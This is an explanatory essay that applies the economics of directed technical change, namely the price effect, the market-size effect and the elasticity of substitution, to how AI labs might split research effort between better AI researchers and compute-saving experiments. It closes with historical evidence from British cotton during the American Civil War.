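# The price effect and the market-size effect in directing automated AI research

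## Background: the inputs to AI research and the idea that innovation has a direction

Directed technical change is the part of growth economics that studies which inputs innovation improves, rather than how fast technology improves overall. Economists have used it to explain, among other things, why new technology has favored skilled workers in recent decades but favored unskilled workers around 1800. The same question now arises at companies that build AI models, where AI systems do a growing part of the research.

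Suppose a lab can run ten thousand AI researchers at once, each a copy of its best model, but has only enough chips left over to test the ideas of a few hundred. The lab can also put some research effort into improving its own methods. It could make experiments use less compute, for instance by finding ways to learn from a short training run what would otherwise take a long one. Or it could make its AI researchers more capable and efficient, for instance by getting more model output from the same hardware. The first option eases the shortage directly. The second doesn't, but it improves all ten thousand researchers at once. Economists call the incentive to improve the scarce input the price effect and the incentive to improve the abundant input the market-size effect.

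### AI labor and experiment compute

An input is something used to make an output, as flour and ovens are used to make bread. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. This can differ greatly from the average output per unit. For example, ten thousand AI researchers may together produce a great deal while one more would add almost nothing.

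AI labor, written L, is the thinking, coding and judging that AI systems do as researchers, and it has grown quickly. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run models as internal coders rose 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have been below 1% at the beginning of 2026. OpenAI does not give the level it has since reached.

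A large quantity of AI labor may also not produce a large quantity of good research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts, with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments, reached 15% of the human technique's gain. This is an early result from a single technique, but it is a reason not to assume that the ten thousand would all be as capable as senior scientists.

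Experiment compute, written C, is the computing power that a lab uses to test research ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes it from inference compute, which runs the AI researchers, and from the compute that trains the finished model. The distinction matters because a chip cannot run an AI researcher and test an idea at the same time. According to Anthropic, writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time at the company, but they still take experiment compute. The company thinks that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments it can run and how quickly.

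Outsiders know only roughly how much compute labs spend on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with just under 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The figure was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The remainder includes experiments, but also synthetic data and models that the companies trained but never released. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no data on the other input, what labs spend on running models as researchers. Nobody outside the labs can therefore say how unbalanced the ratio of L to C has become.

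Each input has an efficiency. Experiment efficiency, $A_C$, is how much useful evidence a lab gets from one unit of experiment compute. Labor efficiency, $A_L$, is how much research work it gets from one unit of AI labor, or from the compute that runs it. For example, OpenAI described in July 2026 how better caching and faster low-level code got more model output from the same hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, achieved several of these gains autonomously.

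This picture leaves out human researchers, who are still an input. Cunningham and colleagues count them separately from experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. The picture also treats doubling the number of AI researchers as equivalent to doubling their productivity. Tadepalli objects that, on this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates the range of tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. The simpler picture is good enough for asking which input to improve, provided that "better AI researchers" is understood to cover both the range of tasks and the work done per unit of compute.

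### The elasticity of substitution

How much a lab loses by being short of experiments depends on how well AI labor can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a producer uses when their relative price changes by one percent. If experiment compute becomes 10% more expensive relative to labor and σ is 0.5, a cost-minimizing lab cuts its ratio of compute to labor by about 5% and spends relatively more on compute than before. If σ is 2, it cuts the ratio by about 20% and spends relatively less. If σ is 1, the changes in price and quantity cancel, and the split of spending doesn't change. Economists therefore call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. Nobody inside a lab sells AI labor for experiment compute, so the ratio of the two inputs' marginal products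 takes the place of their relative price.

Taxis and drivers are complements. A firm with fifty taxis and fifty drivers gains little from one more driver, except perhaps by running the taxis for longer hours. Electricity from gas and electricity from coal are substitutes, because customers cannot tell them apart and the grid can use whichever is cheaper.

The usual way to put this into mathematics is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, writes it for workers and machines, with an efficiency term on each. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a version without those terms to AI research. Put together, the two give

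$$F = \left[\gamma\,(A_C C)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,(A_L L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here F is the lab's effective research effort, and γ, a number between zero and one, is the weight on compute. The same effort may bring less progress over time if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

As σ goes to zero, F becomes the smaller of $A_C C$ and $A_L L$, so increasing only the larger one adds nothing. As σ goes to infinity, F becomes a weighted sum, and enough labor can replace any amount of compute. At σ = 1, F becomes $(A_C C)^{\gamma}(A_L L)^{1-\gamma}$, the Cobb-Douglas form, in which 1% more labor adds (1 − γ)% to effort, however much labor the lab already has.

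The table shows how much these cases differ as AI labor grows, with experiment compute and both efficiencies fixed at 1 and γ at one half.

| σ | F when L = 1 | F when L = 100 | F when L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | 50.5 | 5,000.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 30.3 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in AI labor not quite doubles research effort, and the next hundredfold increase adds almost nothing. Whenever σ is below one, labor alone cannot raise research effort above a ceiling of $\gamma^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)} A_C C$. Doubling experiment efficiency doubles this ceiling. How far σ is below one also matters, because the ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5 but 512 at σ = 0.9, which a lab might not come near for a long time.

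Whitfill and Wu set out the main arguments on whether labor can substitute for compute in AI research, and there are reasonable ones on both sides. More labor can reduce the number of experiments needed, because researchers can design each test more carefully, choose the tests likely to be most informative, and settle details at small scale first. But an idea eventually has to be tested with a lot of compute, however much thought goes into it. I think both arguments can be right, because they may describe different stages of research.

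A lab's first few hundred AI researchers may well replace experiments with thought, but by the time it adds its last few thousand, there may be no experiments left that thought can replace. The CES function rules this out because it assumes, for convenience rather than from evidence, that the elasticity of substitution σ is the same at every ratio of labor to compute. Cunningham and colleagues prefer not to commit to a particular function because, they argue, nobody yet understands well enough how humans and AI systems differ as researchers.

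### From Hicks to Kiley

The idea that scarcity steers invention goes back to the British economist John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932) he called a change in the relative prices of inputs "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that uses less of whatever has become more expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, and Hicks thought this had encouraged labor-saving inventions.

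He left it unclear what economizing means. Acemoglu (2014) points out in *Localized and Biased Technologies* that it could mean augmenting the expensive input, so that each unit does more work, or progress biased against that input, which lowers its marginal product relative to the other's. When σ is below one, the same invention can do both. For example, a compute-saving invention might augment compute by letting each unit of experiment compute do the work of two. A lab whose inputs are complements then has less need for more compute, and labor's marginal product rises relative to compute's, so the invention is biased toward labor.

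The economist W. E. G. Salter raised a more basic objection in 1960. A firm wants to lower its total costs, so when wages rise it welcomes any invention that does this, whether the invention saves labor or machinery. A competitive firm also hires each input up to the point where the last unit adds just as much value as it costs, so no input is more expensive than another relative to what its last unit adds, as Hicks's argument required. By the same reasoning, an AI lab short of chips should still prefer a cheap, large improvement in its AI researchers to an expensive, small one in its experiments.

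Charles Kennedy got around this problem in 1964 by supposing that firms face a trade-off in which faster progress in augmenting labor means slower progress in augmenting capital. Later writers call this trade-off the innovation possibilities frontier. Even a firm that cares only about total cost must then choose a direction, and in Kennedy's model it chooses the mix that cuts its costs fastest, given each input's share of those costs. Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps extended the model in 1965 and showed that such an economy settles into a constant division of income between labor and capital if σ is below one. If σ is above one, a rise in labor's share leads to labor-augmenting progress that raises the share again, and the economy moves further from a constant division.

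In Kennedy's model, no one had a reason to do the research. William Nordhaus raised this objection in "Some Skeptical Thoughts on the Theory of Induced Innovation" (1973), asking who carries out the research and who pays for it. Kennedy took the frontier as given, so the theory replaced an unexplained technology with an unexplained menu of technologies. Economists of the 1960s could not easily fix this. If a firm doubles its workers and machines, its output doubles, and if it also doubles the efficiency of each, its output quadruples. A firm that takes prices as given and can choose all of these therefore has no best size. Under competition, it also has no money left to pay researchers, because wages and the cost of machines use up all its revenue.

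In 1969, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz suggested that firms improve mainly the techniques they already use, partly by learning on the job. Acemoglu notes that this would favor the abundant input, the opposite of what Hicks's work would suggest. But learning on the job does not explain research that companies do deliberately and for profit.

Around 1990, Paul Romer and others developed growth models in which inventors get a temporary monopoly over what they invent, and the profit pays for the inventing. Daron Acemoglu (1998) and Michael Kiley (1999) let such inventors choose between designing machines for skilled workers and designing them for unskilled workers, depending on which is more profitable. Both economists were writing about the skilled workforce, which had grown while technology continued to favor it. That is hard to explain if invention saves only scarce inputs. Acemoglu's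 *Directed Technical Change* (2001) includes both the price effect and the market-size effect, and their strength depends on the elasticity of substitution. The inventors in these models sell to many users, whereas an AI lab pays for its own research and is the first to use what it finds.

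## The two effects and the elasticity that decides between them

Acemoglu's model of directed technical change, published in its final form in 2002, shows which input profit-seeking inventors improve. It describes a whole economy rather than a single lab, and Acemoglu had skilled and unskilled workers in mind. The steps are easiest to follow in that setting, and the result applies to AI labor and experiment compute with little change.

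### What an inventor earns

The economy makes its final output from two goods. Unskilled workers, L, make one of them, and skilled workers, Z, make the other. Each group uses its own machines, such as checkout scanners for cashiers and engineering software for engineers. An inventor therefore has to decide which group to design for.

Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a lecture course at MIT, gives the output of the skilled workers' good as

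$$Y_Z = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\left(\int_0^{N_Z} x_Z(v)^{1-\beta}\,dv\right) Z^{\beta}$$

Here $N_Z$ is the number of types of machine for skilled workers, $x_Z(v)$ is how many machines of type v they use, and β, which is between zero and one, is the workers' share of the revenue from the good. The other good has the same equation, with $N_L$ and L. Progress in this model means more types of machine. When $N_Z$ doubles, each skilled worker can do the work of two, so $N_Z$ is the efficiency of skilled workers and $N_L$ is the efficiency of unskilled workers.

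An inventor gets a permanent patent on each new type of machine and sells the machine to producers. A producer buys machines until the last one adds only as much revenue as it costs. At a machine price of q, this gives a demand of $(p_Z/q)^{1/\beta} Z$, where $p_Z$ is the price of the good that skilled workers make. A 1% increase in q loses the same percentage of sales whatever the level of q, so the inventor's best price is a fixed multiple of the production cost. Acemoglu measures costs in units that make this best price 1 and the profit on each machine β. An inventor's profits from a machine for skilled workers and from one for unskilled workers are then

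$$\pi_Z = \beta\, p_Z^{1/\beta}\, Z \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_L = \beta\, p_L^{1/\beta}\, L$$

The inventor's profit rises with the number of workers because each additional worker needs machines, while the inventor pays for the design only once. It also rises with the price of the good because producers buy more machines when their good sells for more. Their purchases rise more than proportionally with the price, since the exponent 1/β is greater than one. If β is one half, doubling the price quadruples the inventor's profit.

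Dividing one profit by the other separates the two effects:

$$\frac{\pi_Z}{\pi_L} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{p_Z}{p_L}\right)^{1/\beta}}_{\text{price effect}} \times \underbrace{\frac{Z}{L}}_{\text{market-size effect}}$$

When skilled workers are scarce, the goods they produce are expensive, which draws inventors toward machines for skilled workers. But scarcity also means those machines have fewer users, which makes inventing them less attractive.

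### Why the answer changes at an elasticity of one

If the number of skilled workers rises, they make more of their good, and its price falls relative to the other good's. The more readily buyers switch between the two goods, the smaller the fall. Acemoglu measures how readily they switch by ε, the elasticity of substitution between the goods. When the relative quantity of a good rises by 1%, its relative price falls by 1/ε percent.

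Output itself depends on price, because producers buy fewer machines when their good sells for less. Solving for both together gives

$$\left(\frac{p_Z}{p_L}\right)^{1/\beta} = k \left(\frac{N_Z\, Z}{N_L\, L}\right)^{-1/\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 1 + \beta(\varepsilon - 1)$$

where k is a constant that depends on the importance of each good in final output. The σ in this equation is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of workers, because a 1% rise in the relative number of skilled workers lowers their relative wage by 1/σ percent. It is always on the same side of one as ε. With β at one half, an ε of 3 gives a σ of 2, and an ε of 0.5 gives a σ of 0.75.

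Putting this price into the ratio of profits gives the relative return to improving Z rather than L:

$$\frac{\pi_Z}{\pi_L} = k\left(\frac{N_Z}{N_L}\right)^{-1/\sigma} \underbrace{\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{-1/\sigma}}_{\text{price}} \times \underbrace{\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)}_{\text{market size}} = k\left(\frac{N_Z}{N_L}\right)^{-1/\sigma}\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

A 1% rise in Z/L always enlarges the relative market by 1%, but the size of the price effect depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, the price effect lowers the relative return by 2%, which more than cancels the larger market, so inventors turn to the input that has become relatively scarce. At σ = 2, it lowers the return by only 0.5%, so inventors turn to the input that has become more abundant. At σ = 1, the two effects cancel out, and a change in the relative quantity of the inputs gives inventors no reason to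 change direction.

If a taxi firm has ten drivers for every taxi, a better training course would be worth very little, even though it would improve many drivers, because the firm already has more driving than it can use. A power grid that gets most of its electricity from gas is in the opposite position. Electricity from gas and coal sells for the same price, so there is no price effect, and better gas turbines are worth more than better coal turbines because there are more gas turbines to improve.

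The remaining term, $(N_Z/N_L)^{-1/\sigma}$, is the price effect of past inventions. New machines for skilled workers increase the supply of the good those workers produce and lower its price, which makes the next such machine less profitable. This is why inventors in the basic model don't keep improving only one input.

In terms of spending, the relative return multiplied by $N_Z/N_L$ equals the total wages of skilled workers divided by those of unskilled workers. The value of making an input 1% more efficient is therefore proportional to that input's share of income. Kennedy's model gave the same pattern, but here it comes from inventors seeking profit. As Acemoglu points out, scarcity alone does not determine an input's share, which rises with scarcity if σ is below one and falls if σ is above one.

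### A hundredfold increase in AI labor

In an AI lab, AI labor and experiment compute take the place of the two groups of workers. AI labor produces ideas, code and analysis, and experiment compute produces evidence about which ideas work. What one more idea or one more test result adds to research progress takes the place of a price. If thousands of ideas are waiting for a test, another idea is worth little and another test result is worth a lot. Labor efficiency, $A_L$, and experiment efficiency, $A_C$, take the place of the numbers of machine types. The formula is symmetrical, so the relative return to improving AI labor rather than experiment compute is proportional to

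$$\left(\frac{A_L}{A_C}\right)^{-1/\sigma}\left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where L now stands for AI labor.

Suppose AI labor increases 100-fold while experiment compute and both efficiencies stay the same. The table gives the factor by which each effect changes the relative return to amplifying AI labor.

| σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Combined change in the relative return |
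|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/10,000 | 100 | 1/100 |
| 0.9 | 1/167 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1/100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 100 | 10 |

The same increase in AI labor makes amplifying that labor, relative to saving compute, a hundred times less attractive at an elasticity of σ = 0.5 and ten times more attractive at σ = 2. The effect changes gradually around σ = 1. The two effects together multiply the relative attractiveness by 0.6 at σ = 0.9 and by 1.5 at σ = 1.1, so a lab with an elasticity near one would not lose much by getting the direction wrong, while a lab with an elasticity of 0.5 would.

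The table gives changes in the relative return but not its level. If amplifying labor was a thousand times as rewarding as saving compute, perhaps because the lab had many chips and hardly any researchers, it would still be ten times as rewarding after the hundredfold increase at σ = 0.5. The present level depends on how hard each kind of improvement is to find and on the ratio of AI labor to experiment compute inside the labs, which outsiders don't know.

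The relative return to improving AI labor can fall while the absolute return rises. For example, suppose experiment compute has a weight of one half in the research-effort function F and all quantities start at 1. At σ = 0.9, after a hundredfold increase in AI labor, a 1% gain in labor efficiency adds 5.6 times as much research effort as before, and a 1% gain in experiment efficiency adds 9.3 times as much. The lab's incentive to amplify its AI researchers therefore grows, but its incentive to save compute grows more. At σ = 0.5, the two returns move in opposite directions. After the same increase in AI labor, a 1% gain in labor efficiency adds about one twenty-fifth as much research effort as before, while a 1% gain in experiment efficiency adds almost four times as much.

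### How far the response goes

The relative return changes as inventors respond to it. Suppose that a unit of research spending buys a certain amount of progress on either input, and that past progress does not affect this amount. Inventors work on whichever input pays better until a unit of spending earns the same on both. Setting the two returns equal and solving for the ratio of efficiencies gives

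$$\frac{A_L}{A_C} = \text{constant} \times \left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

A hundredfold increase in AI labor therefore changes the long-run ratio $A_L/A_C$ by a factor of $100^{\sigma-1}$. At σ = 0.5 the factor is 1/10, so experiment efficiency rises tenfold relative to labor efficiency. At σ = 1 the ratio does not change, and at σ = 2 labor efficiency rises a hundredfold relative to experiment efficiency.

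At σ = 0.5 this makes up for only part of the shortage. AI labor per unit of compute has risen a hundredfold, and experiments have become ten times as efficient relative to labor, so the ratio of effective labor to effective compute, $A_L L/(A_C C)$, is still ten times what it was. The closer σ is to zero, the more nearly research restores the original balance. At σ = 2, research adds to the imbalance, and the ratio ends up 10,000 times what it was.

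In the basic model, inventors work on only one input until the two inputs reach the new ratio, and then improve both at the same rate. At σ = 0.5, an AI industry that followed this path would stop all work on amplifying AI labor until experiments had become ten times as efficient. The path is this extreme because the model assumes that the tenth improvement to an input is no harder to find than the first.

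Acemoglu (2005), in *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, drops that assumption. In one example, a central research organization chooses both efficiencies to maximize output minus the cost of research, and the cost of reaching an efficiency A is proportional to $A^{1+\kappa}$, with κ above zero. (Acemoglu writes this parameter as δ. It works in the opposite direction to state dependence, in which past progress on an input makes further progress on it cheaper.) Each further improvement then costs more than the last, so the organization always does some work on both inputs. The response of the ratio of efficiencies becomes

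$$\frac{\text{percentage change in } A_L/A_C}{\text{percentage change in } L/C} = \frac{\sigma-1}{1+\sigma\kappa}$$

This has the same sign as before but is smaller. With κ = 1, a hundredfold increase in AI labor raises experiment efficiency 4.6-fold relative to labor efficiency at σ = 0.5, instead of tenfold. At σ = 2, it raises labor efficiency 4.6-fold relative to experiment efficiency, instead of a hundredfold. The cost of research thus strongly affects the size of the response but not its direction, which depends only on whether σ is above or below one.

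The research organization in the example has no patents and gives its technology to producers for free. Acemoglu shows that a monopolist who sells the technology solves the same kind of problem and responds to the supply of inputs in the same way. The threshold at one therefore does not come from the patent system or from competition among inventors, which is another reason the example matters for AI labs.

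The analysis so far assumes a one-time increase in AI labor. If AI labor keeps growing faster than experiment compute, the direction of research keeps responding too. Economists know a similar case from history, in which capital grows much faster than the number of workers. If σ between capital and labor is below one, as Acemoglu thinks the evidence shows, inventors raise the efficiency of labor faster than the efficiency of capital. In a lab, AI labor is the faster-growing input, so it corresponds to capital, and experiment compute corresponds to human labor. At σ = 0.5, each doubling of AI labor per unit of compute would eventually raise experiment efficiency by about 41% relative to the efficiency of AI labor.

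Even then, research would not be purely compute-saving. In Acemoglu's model, inventors still make some improvements to capital, except in the extreme case where progress on one input does nothing to make progress on the other easier. A lab that worked on both compute-saving methods and better AI researchers could therefore face an elasticity above or below one. The two cases would differ in how the mix changed as AI labor became more abundant.

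### Augmenting an input and being biased toward it

It would be natural to expect progress that augments an input also to be biased toward it, so that better AI researchers make another AI researcher relatively more valuable. This happens only if σ is above one. The ratio of marginal products is

$$\frac{MP_L}{MP_C} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{A_L}{A_C}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{-\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

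where γ is the weight on compute in the research-effort function. When σ is below one, the power on $A_L/A_C$ is negative, so raising labor efficiency lowers the relative marginal product of labor.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of AI labor and one unit of experiment compute, with σ = 0.5, equal weights on the two inputs, and both efficiencies at 1. If it doubles its labor efficiency, each AI researcher does twice the work, but the lab already had far more of this work than it could test. The marginal product of AI labor falls by about half, and that of compute rises by 1%. If the lab instead doubles its experiment efficiency, the marginal product of compute almost doubles, but that of AI labor almost quadruples because the lab can now test many more ideas. So the compute-saving improvement augments compute but is biased toward AI labor.

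This changes what the theory predicts about bias. When AI labor becomes abundant and σ is below one, inventors improve experiment efficiency, and this is biased toward AI labor. When σ is above one, inventors improve labor efficiency, and this too is biased toward AI labor. In the basic model the induced change in technology multiplies the relative marginal product of the more abundant input by

$$\left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{\frac{(\sigma-1)^2}{\sigma}}$$

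if L/C is the factor by which AI labor has grown relative to compute. The square makes the power positive on both sides of one. At σ = 0.5 and at σ = 2, a hundredfold increase in AI labor leads to a change in technology that raises labor's relative marginal product tenfold, in one case through compute-saving research and in the other through better AI researchers. Acemoglu calls this result weak equilibrium bias. The only exception is σ = 1, where the ratio of the efficiencies doesn't change and would make no difference if it did.

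In his lectures, Acemoglu also states the result by saying that the market-size effect "always dominates the price effect". This is a claim about bias and does not mean that inventors always do better by augmenting the abundant input. Someone who read it that way would advise every lab with plentiful AI researchers to augment them further. Acemoglu (2005) complains that applied economists sometimes make a related mistake by treating the ratio of two efficiencies as a measure of bias.

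The history of skilled and unskilled work fits weak bias. Around 1800 many unskilled workers were moving to British cities, and new methods of production replaced skilled artisans. Interchangeable parts spread from firearms to clocks, locks and eventually bicycles, replacing work with chisel and file. In the twentieth century the number of educated workers grew, and new technology raised the demand for them. Most estimates of σ between skilled and unskilled workers are between 1.4 and 2, so new technology in the later period should have both augmented skilled workers and favored them. But Acemoglu developed the theory partly to explain these two episodes, so they are weak evidence for it.

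Whether Hicks's sentence about expensive inputs is correct also depends on whether it is read as a claim about augmenting or about bias. If economizing on experiment compute means augmenting it, the theory implies that Hicks is right when σ is below one and wrong when σ is above one. But many economists took Hicks to mean that technology becomes less biased toward an input as the input becomes abundant and cheap. Acemoglu judges that this is never correct, because technology becomes more biased toward such an input. The two readings therefore give opposite answers when σ is below one, for example at σ = 0.5.

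That verdict is a little unfair to Hicks. An invention that "economizes on compute" could also mean one biased against compute, which is arguably the plainer reading. Read this way, his claim holds in the theory whenever σ differs from one, because technology becomes biased against an input that becomes scarce. This reading also fits his own example of labor-saving inventions in Europe.

### When abundance raises an input's value

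Weak bias concerns only the effect of the new technology. The increase in AI labor also directly lowers labor's relative marginal product, and this effect is usually larger. Substituting the long-run ratio of efficiencies into the ratio of marginal products shows that labor's relative marginal product changes in proportion to $(L/C)^{\sigma-2}$. If σ is above 2, the exponent is positive, and an input becomes relatively more valuable as it becomes more abundant. Acemoglu calls this strong equilibrium bias. The table shows both stages for a hundredfold increase in AI labor.

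| σ | Relative marginal product of AI labor before technology responds | Long-run change in $A_L/A_C$ | Relative marginal product of AI labor in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/10,000 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |
| 1 | 1/100 | 1 | 1/100 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4.6 | 10,000 | 100 |

Acemoglu uses strong bias to explain the wages of American college graduates, whose numbers rose quickly. Their wage advantage over other workers shrank in the 1970s and then grew sharply in the 1980s. He argues that the larger supply of graduates first lowered their relative wage, which rose again once inventors had time to design technology for the larger group. In the basic model, a σ between 1.4 and 2 is too low to produce this pattern. The college advantage would recover only partly, unless past progress on an input makes further progress on it easier, which lowers the σ required, or something else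 also favored graduates.

Strong bias is probably less relevant to a single lab than to a whole economy. It requires that one group of people chooses how much of an input to use and another chooses the technology. Producers take the available machines as given and inventors take the number of workers as given, so neither considers changing both at once. A company that controls both decisions would never want more of an input because its price had risen, even in the long run. An AI lab decides both how many AI researchers to run and how to improve them, so it should want fewer of them when their cost rises.

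### How general the threshold is

These results assume a production function in which σ is the same at every ratio of the inputs. The published version of Acemoglu's paper on bias, *Equilibrium Bias of Technology* (Acemoglu, 2007), establishes weak bias for any menu of technologies that only augment inputs. The proof in the 2005 version does not need a constant σ, but it does require two inputs with one efficiency each, and some conditions on how output and research costs respond when everything is scaled up together. When σ varies, the elasticity that matters is the one at the current ratio of inputs.

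The better direction for a lab can therefore change as AI labor grows. Suppose that σ is 2 during the first tenfold increase in AI labor, because careful thought can still replace many experiments, and 0.5 during the next tenfold increase, because most of those experiments are gone. With both efficiencies unchanged, the relative return to amplifying labor first rises to 3.2 times its original level and then falls to about a third of the original level. A lab that kept amplifying its AI researchers because this had worked early on could then be choosing the worse direction. It could make the same mistake by relying on an elasticity measured at an earlier ratio of labor to compute.

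The result about relative bias does not extend to every kind of technology. One of Acemoglu's counterexamples has a single technology, θ, that raises the marginal product of Z in proportion to θ and the marginal product of L in proportion to θ². When Z becomes more abundant, improving θ becomes more worthwhile. But the improvement raises L's marginal product by a larger percentage than Z's, so technology becomes biased against Z. Something similar could happen in an AI lab if one advance, such as a more capable base model, improved both its AI researchers and its experiments but improved the experiments more.

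In another counterexample, the choice of technology changes the elasticity of substitution itself. This could happen in AI research if a lab found a reliable way to predict the results of large training runs by reasoning about small ones. AI labor could then replace experiments that it cannot replace now. Such a method might not count as an increase in either labor efficiency or experiment efficiency, because its main effect would be to raise σ.

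A weaker result still holds in these cases. Under fairly mild assumptions, when an input becomes more abundant, technology changes in a way that raises that input's marginal product, with the quantities of all inputs held fixed. Acemoglu calls this absolute bias because it involves no comparison with the other input. In both counterexamples, the new technology raises the marginal product of the abundant input, but raises that of the other input more. For a lab with plentiful AI labor, absolute bias implies research that makes an additional AI researcher more useful, which at σ = 0.5 means compute-saving research.

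## Tests of the theory in cotton, energy and medicine

To test whether the threshold elasticity of substitution is one, economists need an input whose supply changed for reasons unrelated to invention and an estimate of how well other inputs could replace it. The elasticity was high in British cotton spinning in the 1860s and has been low in American energy use since the 1970s. Drug development comes close to isolating the market-size effect, because an additional patient does not reduce the value of treating the others.

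### Cotton: a high elasticity

In 1860 Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. After the American Civil War began in 1861, a naval blockade cut off most of the supply from the South, and India's share of British imports reached 74% in 1862. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, used this shock to study which kind of cotton inventors worked on. The shock did not originate with British inventors, and the British government barely intervened in the cotton market.

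Indian cotton competed with the cheaper grades of American cotton, but it needed different machines. Its small seeds clung to the fiber, and American saw gins tended to cut the fiber while removing the seeds. It was also dirty, partly because middlemen added dirt and salt water to make it heavier. Three kinds of machine dealt with these problems: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibers; and carding machines designed to remove dirt. Improving any of these machines augmented Indian cotton, because mills got more yarn from each bale.

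If σ between the two cottons was above one, inventors should have turned to Indian cotton, which had become relatively abundant. If σ was below one, they should have looked for ways to get more out of scarce American cotton. Hanlon reports several estimates of σ. Some come from how British spending on each cotton varied with prices, a method the economist Douglas Irwin had used in 2003. Others use American weather. A long growing season in the South increased the supply of American cotton without changing technology, so the response of relative prices shows how easily buyers switched between the two cottons.

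| Method | Years of data | Estimate of σ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and prices (Irwin) | 1820–1859 | 1.96 | standard error 0.80 |
| Spending and prices (Hanlon) | 1820–1859 | 1.58 | standard error 1.28 |
| Spending and prices (Hanlon) | 1840–1859 | 2.19 | standard error 1.26 |
| Spending and prices (Hanlon) | 1865–1884 | 2.38 | standard error 0.97 |
| Length of the American growing season (Hanlon) | 1837–1860 | 13 to 55 | 95% intervals start at 5.5 or higher |

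All of these estimates are above one, but a 95% interval around Irwin's would run from about 0.4 to 3.5. The weather estimates rule out an elasticity near one, though they use only 24 yearly observations. Hanlon considers the available estimates too imprecise to test the model's quantitative predictions. They are good enough to support a prediction about direction, though a slightly uncertain one.

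The prediction was right. Hanlon collected British patents for 1855 to 1876 from about 1,500 pages of printed records and compared the three kinds of machine with 19 other technologies for preparing and spinning fiber. Patents on the machines for Indian cotton roughly tripled during the war relative to the others. To check whether this was chance, he tried all 1,540 ways of choosing three technologies out of the 22, and practically none of the other choices showed such a large increase. A stricter test for small samples gives a p-value of 0.044. Patents valuable enough that their owners paid to renew them after three years rose by at least as much, but that increase is not statistically significant on the stricter test.

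The new machines also seem to have reduced the waste from Indian cotton. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used, by weight, in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% in 1866–1868. The waste from other cotton stayed at around 10%. These figures are rough because he had to estimate the waste for each kind of cotton from a national total.

The patents are less informative about American cotton. British mills already had machines that suited it, and none of the 19 comparison technologies is a way to use less of it. The patents therefore show clearly that inventors turned to Indian cotton, but any unsuccessful attempt to use less American cotton might not appear in them.

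Hanlon also tested strong equilibrium bias, the prediction that an input ends up relatively more valuable after becoming more abundant if the elasticity is above two. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at the start of the war. By 1863 it had recovered to its prewar level, and it stayed near or above that level into the early 1870s, although Indian cotton was still relatively much more abundant than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become relatively abundant, but contemporary reports said these supplies were too small to justify much new machinery. Their relative prices stayed low, except for Egypt's after poor harvests. This comparison is good evidence that the new machines raised the price of Indian cotton, and it illustrates the market-size effect.

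The size of the price changes fits the theory less well. Imports from India rose at least twelvefold relative to imports from America between 1860 and 1862. With σ at 2 and no new technology, this should have cut the relative price of Indian cotton by about 70%, but the average for 1862 was less than 10% below the prewar level. With σ at 13, the predicted fall would be closer, at about 18%. But the relative price would then rise enormously in the long run in Acemoglu's basic model, and the actual price never averaged more than about 15% above its prewar level in any year.

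A close fit would be surprising, because mills could store cotton for up to a year, traders in 1862 probably knew that better machines were coming, and American supplies recovered before technology could adjust fully. Still, the cotton case supports the direction of the predicted effects much better than their size.

Learning on the job could also explain the direction of invention. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, apparently produced no gins before the war and then went through four designs in about four years. Its engineers may have improved gins because they were now making them, without anyone first calculating that a larger market would pay for the research. Hanlon takes this explanation seriously and leaves the question open.

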